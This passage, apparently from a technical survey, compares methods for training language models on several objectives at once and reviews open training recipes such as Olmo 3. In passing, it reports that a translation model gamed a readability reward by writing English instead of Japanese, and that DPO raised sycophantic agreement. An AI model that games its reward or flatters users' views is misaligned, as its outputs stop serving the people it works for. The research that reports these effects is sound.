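Suppose the stored choices compare B with C on helpfulness alone, where B leads by 0.3, and a reward model scores B 0.2 lower than C on warmth. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO on accurate win rates would have a target margin of 3. With equal weights on the two qualities, MODPO's target is 0.5, because B's lead on the weighted sum is only 0.05. The reward model supplies the size of the warmth gap, which a choice between B and C would not show. But if B wins on helpfulness every time, the loss still pushes the margin up without limit, as in ordinary DPO.

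Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF, which trains the student with PPO on the same weighted sum. They trained a separate model for each setting of the weights and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of models that no other model beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

The MODPO experiment on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness used 10,000 examples with prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Two existing reward models labelled the pairs and later graded the students. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as PPO's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and PPO slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a student exploring on its own soon learns to be harmless by refusing to answer.

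On long answers to factual questions, MODPO beat PPO for all three pairs of objectives tested. However, this experiment used the same reward models for training and evaluation, and two of them gave only +1 or −1 for each part of a reply, which may have made PPO's gradients noisier. Training one model on the safety task took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with PPO. On the question-answering task, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with PPO.

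In this direct comparison of offline and online training on the same combined target, the offline method did better. But the PPO students in the safety experiment learned from new reward models fitted to the stored choices, not from the reward models that later graded them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the methods would compare if the teacher could score the student's fresh replies itself. PPO's performance also depends heavily on tuning, as Xu and colleagues found with competitive programming. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic evaluators, combined objectives only by weighted sums, and didn't test multi-turn conversations.

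MODPO's loss doesn't require a weighted sum. The paper's appendix shows that MODPO also works with randomly labelled pairs if reward models supply every objective. Random labels favour neither reply, so the loss is lowest when βm equals the reward gap. This is close to Fisch and colleagues' method of fitting score gaps. The reward can then be any function of a reply, including the lower of its two scores. An offline student could therefore learn how replies rank on their lower score and how far apart they are, though Zhou and colleagues' experiments all used weighted sums.

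### MOPO: floors under the averages

MOPO needs no reward models. For each objective, it considers the probability that a student's reply would beat a stored one. It maximises the average of this probability for a main objective, minus a KL penalty with strength τ, and requires the average for every other objective to stay above a floor. The best policy has the form

π_ref(y | x) × exp([P_main(y) + Σ λ_k P_k(y)] / τ)

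divided by a normaliser. P_main and P_k are the reply's win probabilities on the main objective and on objective k. If the average for objective k is below its floor, training raises the multiplier λ_k, and if the average is comfortably above the floor, λ_k falls. The student then imitates the stored replies, giving each one a weight equal to the ratio of its probability under this policy to its probability under the reference policy.

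A target defined on averages requires this reweighting, which works on fixed pairs because training changes the weights but not the labels. It also means that MOPO controls only averages. Suppose a developer used the scores in the four-reply example to maximise help while keeping average warmth at or above 0.55. Without a KL penalty, the best student would write B 70 per cent of the time and A 30 per cent. Average warmth would be exactly 0.55, but the 30 per cent of people who got A would receive sympathy and hardly any advice.

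Agnihotri and colleagues make two changes for practical use. A finite dataset can overstate how often a reply wins, so they apply each floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average. And because the right floors are unknown, the algorithm resets each one at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of the average that a recent version of the student achieved, and updates the reference policy as well. With this schedule, the floors prevent large losses from one stage to the next, but they no longer guarantee a level that the developer chose.

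The largest test used three objectives, with Zephyr-7B as the starting model. These are some of the normalised average rewards:

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

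PARM trains one model that takes the user's weights for the objectives as an input. Of the multi-objective methods, MOPO scored highest on helpfulness and humour, and PARM scored highest on harmlessness. The two tied on their lowest average score. Each reinforcement learning run optimised only one reward, so these runs show how poorly a model can score on the other objectives when training ignores them, but not what online training on the combined target would have done.

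The four replies illustrate why DPO gave a weak result on pairs where the objectives agree. The order is B, C, A, D when ranked by help and A, C, B, D when ranked by warmth. The only pairs ordered the same way in both rankings are those that place A, B or C above D. A student trained on those pairs learns to avoid D but learns nothing about the trade-off among the other three.

MODPO scored surprisingly low here given its results in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The tasks, models and tuning all differed, so rankings of multi-objective methods evidently depend a good deal on how each group sets up its comparison.

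### A formula for helpfulness and safety

Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization also applies its rule to each reply, but it requires less detailed labels than MINT. The data record which of two replies is more helpful and, separately, whether each reply is safe. From these labels, a formula sets the margin that the student should reach between the more helpful reply and the less helpful one:

(1.5 × S_more − 0.5 × S_less − α) / τ

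S is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, and the experiments used α = 0.5. The training loss is the squared difference between the student's margin and this target, as in IPO.

| More helpful reply | Less helpful reply | Target margin × τ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

A negative target makes the less helpful reply the preferred one. If both replies are unsafe, the student should favour the less helpful one, because detailed harmful instructions do more damage than vague ones. The targets are finite and come in two sizes, so this method keeps slightly more information about the strength of a preference than a label that only records which reply was preferred.

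Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning on the product of a safety term and a helpfulness term, each with a constant added. Their proof averages over pairs generated by the policy itself, but the main experiment used public datasets.

That experiment trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 pairs about helpfulness and 30,000 about safety. AlpacaEval measured helpfulness, and a classifier measured how often the trained model replied harmlessly to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

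| Training | AlpacaEval | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness data | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO on safety data | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO on both | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO on both | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| PPO with a public reward model | 10.83 | 64.88% |
| Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization | 13.33 | 95.24% |

The new method more than doubled the share of harmless replies compared with DPO on the same mixture. But IPO, which doesn't use the formula, achieved most of that improvement, so the squared loss seems to matter more here than the way the method combines the labels. The formula had a clearer effect in a second experiment, which further trained Zephyr-7B on its own replies to 1,500 harmful prompts. The share of harmless replies rose from 62.94 per cent to 88.79 per cent with the new method, 72.82 per cent with IPO and 74.39 per cent with DPO.

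PPO did poorly in both experiments, but its reward model may be the cause. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the public reward model they used scored safe and unsafe replies too similarly for PPO to learn from the scores. For a fair test of online training, PPO would have needed a reward based on the same safety labels.

### Requesting a balance in the prompt

Controllable Preference Optimization lets users set the balance between objectives when they use the model. The prompt contains a marker for each score the user wants, such as a helpfulness of 5 out of 5. The student first learns to imitate replies labelled with their own scores, then trains with DPO on pairs ranked by a combined score. This combined score is a weighted sum with one term for each objective. If the prompt requests a score for an objective, the term is minus the distance between the reply's score and the requested one.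 Otherwise, the term is the reply's score.

The order of B and C therefore depends on the request. With equal weights, a request for 0.6 on both help and warmth makes C the best of the four replies, because C matches it exactly. A request for the maximum on both makes B the best. No reply can exceed the maximum, so ranking replies by how close they are to it is the same as ranking them by the sum of their scores, which is the rule that prefers B to C.

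Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 120,000 pairs in the DPO stage. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 10 on a separate test for each objective:

| Training and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no request | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO, a variant of DPO, no request | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, highest helpfulness | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
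| Controllable, highest honesty | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, highest harmlessness | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The paper reports an average of 7.69 for its method, taking the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scores each from the run that requested that quality. No single request gave a higher average than Curry-DPO.

These results show that one offline run can produce a model that lets users change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining, but not that the model can be highly helpful and highly harmless at once. To get the 7.69 in practice, someone would have to recognise each dangerous prompt beforehand and attach the request for harmlessness to it.

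## Experiments that optimise several objectives online

When a student writes its own replies during training, a judge can score each one on every quality, and the developer can combine the scores by any rule before updating the student. The update can then use the sizes of the scores, which stored choices between replies don't record. Fisch and colleagues also used these sizes by fitting the gaps between stored scores, but stored scores describe old replies and don't measure how helpful or warm the student's replies have since become.

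Online training scores a fresh sample of the student's replies at every step. If a reply's value depends on what else the student writes, the developer can therefore recalculate that value for each new batch.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Suppose the developer of the chatbot wants to raise the minimum of averages, meaning whichever of average help and average warmth is lower. The reward can be a weighted sum with weight w on help and 1 − w on warmth. After each batch, training changes the weight by the rule

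w ← w + η × (average warmth − average help)

where η is a small step size. With β = 0.1, a student trained to the end with w fixed at 0.6 would write B 73 per cent of the time and average 0.76 for help but only 0.49 for warmth. With w fixed at 0.4, it would write A 58 per cent of the time and average 0.45 for help and 0.72 for warmth. The rule lowers w in the first case and raises it in the second. It settles near w = 0.49, where both averages are about 0.61.

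Online training can also enforce a floor under one average with a Lagrange multiplier, as MOPO does offline. To maximise help while keeping average warmth at 0.55 or more, training uses help + λ × warmth as the reward and updates the multiplier λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (0.55 − average warmth))

At λ = 0 the best student writes B 97 per cent of the time, and its warmth averages 0.41. The multiplier λ therefore rises, stopping near 1.11. The student then writes B 62 per cent of the time, A 24 per cent and C 14 per cent, so its warmth averages 0.55 and its help 0.69.

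The student needs many updates to respond to a change in λ, so if λ moves too fast, it keeps rising past the right value and the student swings from one extreme to the other. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, describe constrained methods of this kind as often unstable in practice, although their experiments don't include one.

### What GRPO loses when it normalises a sum

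A student trained online can still miss information in the scores. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), developers with several rewards usually add them up and run GRPO on the total. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can erase differences that the developer cares about.

The simplest case in the GDPO paper has two replies to a prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so each reply's total is 0, 1 or 2. GDPO, the alternative the paper proposes, normalises each reward separately within the group of replies before adding the results.

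| Totals of the two replies | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

(The figures are ±0.71 instead of ±1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation.) Under GRPO, a reply that earns both rewards gets no more credit than a reply that earns one, when each is compared with a reply that earns neither. Under GDPO it gets twice as much, because both rewards add to its advantage. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

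Leaving out GRPO's division also separates these cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But in larger groups it produces far fewer distinct advantages than GDPO does, and it failed badly in one experiment described below.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish replies even when every reply in a group has the same total reward. Their example has three replies that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, just as GRPO does, because each reply's two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel.

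In other groups, GDPO can distinguish between replies with equal total rewards. Suppose one of four replies is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is neither. The first three all have a total of 1. Using the population standard deviation, GDPO gives the correct reply +0.73 and each well-formatted one +0.42, because only one reply earned the correctness reward. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO on a summed reward can never distinguish between replies with equal totals, and they treat this as a defect.

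If the developer's target is the sum of the rewards, this is not a defect, because two replies with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides the weight on each reward by that reward's standard deviation for the prompt. So GDPO restores the lost detail but also changes the target, which then varies from prompt to prompt.

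### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. They averaged the results over five runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and formatted 80.7 per cent of its replies correctly, compared with 76.3 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.9 per cent accuracy with GDPO, compared with 39.2 per cent with GRPO, and formatted 82.2 per cent of its replies correctly, compared with 81.6 per cent.

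GRPO without the division reached 29.3 per cent accuracy on the smaller model, but none of its replies had the correct format. The division doesn't affect how the two rewards compare within a group, so the failure probably came from differences between groups. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so groups with large gaps in correctness may have dominated each batch.

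In mathematics, the rewards were for correct answers and for replies of at most 4,000 tokens. Both methods learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the student broke the limit. What helped was to give the reward for brevity only when the answer was also correct. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on the AIME:

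| Training | Accuracy | Replies over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, brevity always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, brevity always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original rewards, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but both students ended up less accurate than the untrained model. Only GDPO with the conditional reward beat it. When scores are 0 or 1, the conditional reward equals the lower of a reply's two scores, and the successful method added this to the reward for correctness. The rule for combining scores mattered at least as much here as the method of normalising them.

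### When the reward with the largest spread takes over

A second problem arises when rewards have different scales. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward. For uncorrelated rewards in a large group, the correlation is

σ_k / σ

where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k and σ that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the reward with the smaller spread. MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding them, as GDPO later did, but without the final step across the batch. Both correlations then become 0.71, and changing a reward's units no longer affects the result.

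Their clearest example comes from translation into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote no Japanese. It rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and the result scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for a model trained with MO-GRPO.

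The same judge also favoured MO-GRPO for two other models, but its preferences don't always reflect the rewards. For the Qwen model, MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8 per cent of the time. Something that neither reward measured must have changed. MO-GRPO also doesn't fix the underlying fault in the Llama example, where the readability score rates English text as excellent Japanese.

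### Is a large spread signal or noise?

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, recommend the opposite of MO-GRPO. They normalise each reward and then give more weight to rewards with a larger spread in the group, on the grounds that these carry a stronger signal. Writing w_k for the developer's weight on reward k, the advantage of a reply is

Σ w_k × (r_k − mean of r_k) / Σ w_k σ_k

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO on the weighted sum and differs only in the divisor. It therefore keeps GRPO's ranking of replies within each group and brings back GRPO's problem with totals of 0, 1 and 2. It also lets a reward with large units dominate. The new divisor changes only the weight of each group. If the objectives conflict, the total varies less than its parts, and DVAO shrinks the advantages.

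In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) weight each reward in proportion to the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean across the batch. They argue that once a student has mastered an objective, the remaining variation in its score is mostly noise. GDPO magnifies this noise by rescaling every reward to the same spread. In one of their examples, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score become advantages of 1.41.

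When rewards are 0 or 1, SAW strongly favours objectives that the student rarely meets. A reward earned 5 per cent of the time gets 19 times the weight of one earned 95 per cent of the time, although their standard deviations are equal. But an objective can have a large ratio without being behind. When help and warmth both average 0.61 in the four-reply example, SAW with GRPO would put 58 per cent of the weight on help, because help varies more. This would push the student away from the balance that the rule based on averages maintains.

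Take a group in which the student writes A twice, B once and C once. The methods treat these replies quite differently:

| Method | Each A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | −0.90 | +1.51 | +0.30 |
| GDPO before batch normalisation, or MO-GRPO | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| DVAO with equal weights | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| SAW with GRPO, weights from the reference policy | −0.93 | +1.46 | +0.39 |
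| GRPO on the lower score | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 |

Only the last row ranks C first, because it takes the lower of the two scores before normalising. This requires both scores to be on the same scale, since the lower of a score out of 1 and a score out of 10 would almost always be the score out of 1.

In the DVAO paper's own tests, DVAO outperformed GRPO trained on the summed reward. In mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, DVAO averaged 42.2 per cent accuracy and met the length limit 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 39.0 and 96.4 per cent for GRPO. On tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter model, DVAO's accuracy was 56.7 per cent and 76.7 per cent of its replies had the right format, compared with 51.0 and 60.5 per cent for GRPO.

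SAW's gains on tool calling were smaller. Added to GRPO, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.1 on a 3-billion-parameter one. Added to GDPO, it raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 points respectively. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each trained model, which doesn't capture the variation between training runs, so gains this small may be due to chance. In summarisation, SAW raised GRPO's total from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 and GDPO's from 18.8 to 19.1, but the same language model supplied both the rewards and the final scores. SAW lengthened training by less than 3 per cent, whereas choosing weights from each objective's gradients lengthened it by about 160 to 190 per cent.

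The disagreement about variance is partly about where the variance comes from. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' tests, the student chose among 50 options, and the reward with the largest spread was mostly random noise that they had added, so giving it more weight could only do harm. In a group of answers to a hard problem, a large spread may instead mean that some answers are right and others wrong. We can't distinguish these cases from the standard deviation alone, but scoring the same reply several times would at least reveal noise in the judge.

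### Correcting for rewards that overlap

Rewards can also measure much the same thing. If a reply earns points for format and length only when its answer is at least partly correct, the rewards for format, length and correctness tend to rise together, and adding them counts their shared variation several times. Olaleye and colleagues remove this correlation by whitening, which means multiplying the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their correlation matrix.

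It can reverse a reward. Suppose two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger than b. Training pushes the reward with weight b down whenever their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens when the correlation is above 0.55. In a mathematics run, the correlation between accuracy and format was about 0.98 at the start, and the student's format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while its accuracy rose.

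On tool calling with three rewards, whitening raised the average training reward by 3.8 per cent over GDPO and beat it in all seven runs. With four rewards, the gain was 3.9 per cent across three runs. But whitening had lower average accuracy scores than GDPO on new problems, at 0.438 against 0.446 with three rewards and about 0.49 against 0.52 with four. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend their method for improving this accuracy. Weighted reward during training was a poor guide to it, so comparing these methods by their training curves can be misleading.

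### Training a separate policy for each reward

Liang and colleagues avoid combining rewards during training. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy on replies that do badly on any of them. All the policies share one network and differ in a learned prefix added to the prompt. To choose the next token, PRISM adds the logits of the positive policies, with weights α_k, and subtracts γ times the logits of the negative one. The user can change these weights without retraining. The weights satisfy

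Σ α_k − γ = 1

In theory, mixing the positive policies gives the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards, so the positive policies alone could never put C first. With the negative policy added, C would become the best of the four replies once γ exceeded one third, if the penalty depended on the lower score and the positive policies had equal weights. Liang and colleagues used γ = 0.05 when they tested how well users could control the model. PRISM mixes the policies token by token, which doesn't give exactly the same result as mixing their probabilities for whole replies.

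On science questions, PRISM's reported overall score beat the best alternative by 17.8 points for a DeepSeek model, 8.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.6 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The 8.0 appears to result from an arithmetical error, because it relies on an average of 58.45 for three figures (87.95, 29.24 and 25.67) whose mean is 47.62. Correcting this reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. Most of the DeepSeek model's gain came from format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 81 per cent of its replies were correctly formatted with PRISM, compared with 26 per cent with GDPO, but the share of correct answers was only 33 per cent, compared with 28.

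The gains on other tasks were small. In tool calling, PRISM scored 53.5 on the standard accuracy measure against 52.1 for GDPO, and the two were level on a stricter measure. Each added reward also increases the computation and memory needed to generate each token, because each policy has to process the text.

### Conflicting results for the same methods

Most of these experiments include GDPO, so readers can check whether its advantage over GRPO on the summed reward holds across them. Each row below uses its own benchmark or scoring procedure, so results are comparable only within a row.

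| Experiment | Task and model size | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tools, 1.5 billion | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools, 3 billion | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| He and colleagues | Tools, 1.5 billion | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues | Tools, 3 billion | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tools, 1.5 billion, two rewards | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tools, 1.5 billion, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
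| Olaleye and colleagues | Tools, 1.5 billion, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tools, 3 billion | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tools, 7 billion | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 4 billion | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 8 billion | 46.3 | 14.7 |

On tool calling, GDPO is usually a point or two ahead. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics runs, students trained with GDPO did far worse than the untrained models, which scored 25.8 and 33.3. The trained students met the length limit almost perfectly, so they seem to have learned to sacrifice correctness for brevity.

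Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that normalises each reward separately but omits GDPO's final step across the batch, and it scored 38.8 and 45.4. The final step, or their implementation of it, must therefore account for most of the collapse. But Liu and colleagues found that removing this step occasionally caused training to fail. These methods seem sensitive to details, so a developer should compare them with plain GRPO on the intended task.

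Ye and colleagues had more encouraging results from online training with several scores. They used GDPO's normalisation to train a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images, with rewards for correct details, complete coverage and good writing. The model improved on all three of their main benchmarks, largely because of which qualities they chose to reward. By contrast, CapRL, a captioning model of the same size trained for usefulness, gained more on a test of how well its captions answered questions, but judges comparing captions ranked it lower than before, and its captions became about three times as long.

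### Comparing offline and online training on one combined score

These experiments compare ways of using several rewards online, but they don't show whether online training teaches a model a combined target better than training on stored pairs does. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of MODPO with PPO doesn't answer this question either, because PPO wasn't trained on the final judges' own scores in the safety runs. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed different kinds of reward in one run, but each prompt had only one kind.

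A direct test would train four copies of one model on the same prompts. A single frozen judge would give each reply two scores, and the lower score would be the target. The first copy would train with offline DPO on the best and worst of eight stored replies, as in MINT. The second would use online DPO, choosing pairs in the same way from eight fresh replies. The third would use a policy gradient on the lower score. The fourth would train offline on the gaps between the stored scores, to separate the benefit of fresh replies from the benefit of using the sizes of the scores. All four should have similar budgets for computation and judge calls, and each needs several runs.

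The researchers would then repeat the whole experiment with the sum as the target. If students trained on the minimum were no better balanced than students trained on the sum, they would have learned general quality but not the rule. If they were better balanced only when trained online, the stored choices would probably be the bottleneck. A second judge, and preferably people, should also grade the replies.

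## What developers' published training recipes show

Developers who publish their recipes often use both DPO and online reinforcement learning, with DPO first. The longest documented series comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data and its intermediate and finished models. The institute trained Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this order for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same stages for OLMo 2. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer sequence for a small model that specialises in mathematics.

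| Model | Stages, in order | Source of the DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Replies from many models, with a language model as judge |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | A large model's reply chosen over a small model's |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Pairs of the same kind, plus pairs from a judge |
| Limite 1B | Distillation on stored teacher text, DPO, two reinforcement learning runs, two short SFT stages, a third reinforcement learning run | The mathematics pairs from Olmo 3 Think |

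### Pairs from a large model and a small one

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think versions write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Supervised fine-tuning for Think was already a form of distillation, because many of its about 2.3 million examples were written by two other open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

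After that stage, more imitation made the model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on replies from Qwen3-32B, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B scored 83.2. They then built preference pairs with the same replies as the chosen responses and replies from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9.

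The method assumes that the larger model's reply is better, so no judge compared the replies. The researchers took this approach because the older recipes needed a varied pool of models to write candidate replies, and few open models wrote out their reasoning.

By the earlier calculation for pairs of teacher and student replies, DPO on these pairs should teach the student how the large Qwen model differs from the small one. That may be why the same replies did harm when used as examples but helped when used in pairs. But DPO also passes on any habit that is more common in the large model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often Olmo 3 7B showed sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's view whether or not it is right). The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training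 only on pairs of large-model and small-model replies produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

Ettinger and colleagues also found that DPO worked best when they stopped training early. This fits the theory of one-sided labels, since the larger model's response is preferred in every comparison.

### What the reinforcement learning stage added

For reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 Think used a version of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. The roughly 105,000 prompts covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. Programs checked the replies to the first three kinds of prompt. Chat made up about a fifth of the prompts, and a judge scored the student's replies to these from 0 to 1. The judge was normally Qwen3-32B, which had earlier written the chosen replies for DPO.

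The training on precise instructions is a rare published example of combining several requirements on one reply. A prompt could set up to five conditions, such as a word limit, and a reply earned a reward of 1 only if it met all of them, so the reward was the minimum of several yes-or-no scores. IFBench tests this skill with kinds of conditions that did not appear in training. On that benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 30.0 after SFT, 28.3 after DPO and 41.6 after reinforcement learning. This shows that online training on a minimum can work at scale, but not that stored pairs would have failed, because the DPO pairs contrasted a large model's replies with a small one's and were not selected for meeting every condition.

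The Instruct models show a different pattern. Their DPO stage was aimed at conversation, with pairs that covered several turns and favoured concise replies. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the score on AlpacaEval rose from 42.2 to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME, the score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 after DPO and to 57.9 after reinforcement learning. On most of the other tests with checkable answers, however, DPO added more than reinforcement learning did. On MATH, for example, DPO added 12.2 points and reinforcement learning another 6.8.

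### Training with and without DPO

Ettinger and colleagues tested how skipping a training stage would affect the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which the scores after each stage can't show. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from two starting points. The figures are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
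| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The student trained with DPO led by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points after it. If the two stages had taught the same things, most of that lead should have disappeared. It did disappear on some tests that the rewards targeted directly, such as the OMEGA mathematics benchmark, where both students ended with similar scores. On AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning raised scores only a little, the DPO student kept its lead.

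DPO also seems to have prepared the student for reinforcement learning. It raised the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had more correct answers to reward.

The evidence is thin, since each figure comes from a single evaluation run. A third of the final 2.2-point difference comes from GPQA, where the student with all three stages scored 50.2 but the released model averaged only 46.2 over three runs. The student with DPO also had an extra stage of training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other student would have matched it with more reinforcement learning, which kept improving the 32-billion-parameter model long after its first release.

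DPO's lower compute use is still a strong argument for keeping it. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, a full set of DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. Each run therefore used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours, not counting the work of generating the pairs. The first reinforcement learning run took about 5 days. The researchers later continued it for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

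Most of that computation went into generating replies, because Olmo 3's reasoning replies averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter run used 20 machines to generate replies and only 8 to train the model, yet the training machines still spent 75 per cent of their time waiting for replies.

### Limite 1B: more accuracy, but longer replies

Limite 1B has one billion parameters and handles little besides mathematics. It was first trained on 5.5 million stored solutions by VibeThinker-3B, learning to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. It was then trained with DPO on about 18,000 pairs in 140 updates. The DPO loss averaged the log-probability ratios over each reply's tokens instead of summing them, to avoid favouring long or short replies.

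Replies nevertheless grew by between 19 and 59 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The apparent value of the DPO stage therefore depends on how much room the model has to answer. Prignano and colleagues tested it with two limits on reply length. Averaged over their seven benchmarks, the changes in accuracy were:

| Limit on reply length | Change after DPO | Change after the first reinforcement learning run |
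|---|---|---|
| About 61,000 tokens | −0.3 points | +8.4 points |
| About 127,000 tokens | +7.8 points | −0.6 points |

DPO looks useless and reinforcement learning very effective with the shorter limit, but with the longer limit DPO looks responsible for the whole gain. The most likely explanation is that DPO taught the student to solve more problems by reasoning for longer, and that many of those solutions ran past the shorter limit. Reinforcement learning used the shorter limit during training, so it taught the student to finish in time. Replies on the 2025 AIME averaged 27,725 tokens after distillation, 35,506 after DPO and 22,736 after the first reinforcement learning run.

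A second reinforcement learning run achieved little before it became unstable. Prignano and colleagues then returned to imitation, training the student on larger models' new solutions to problems in its weakest areas, mixed with some of its own solutions. With the longer limit, these two short stages and the parameter averaging around them raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points. The last reinforcement learning run, which added a value model to evaluate partial solutions, raised it by another 2.7 points.

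These scores were measured after successive stages and don't compare training with and without DPO. A Limite model that went straight from distillation to reinforcement learning might have reached the same accuracy.

### Distilling a character

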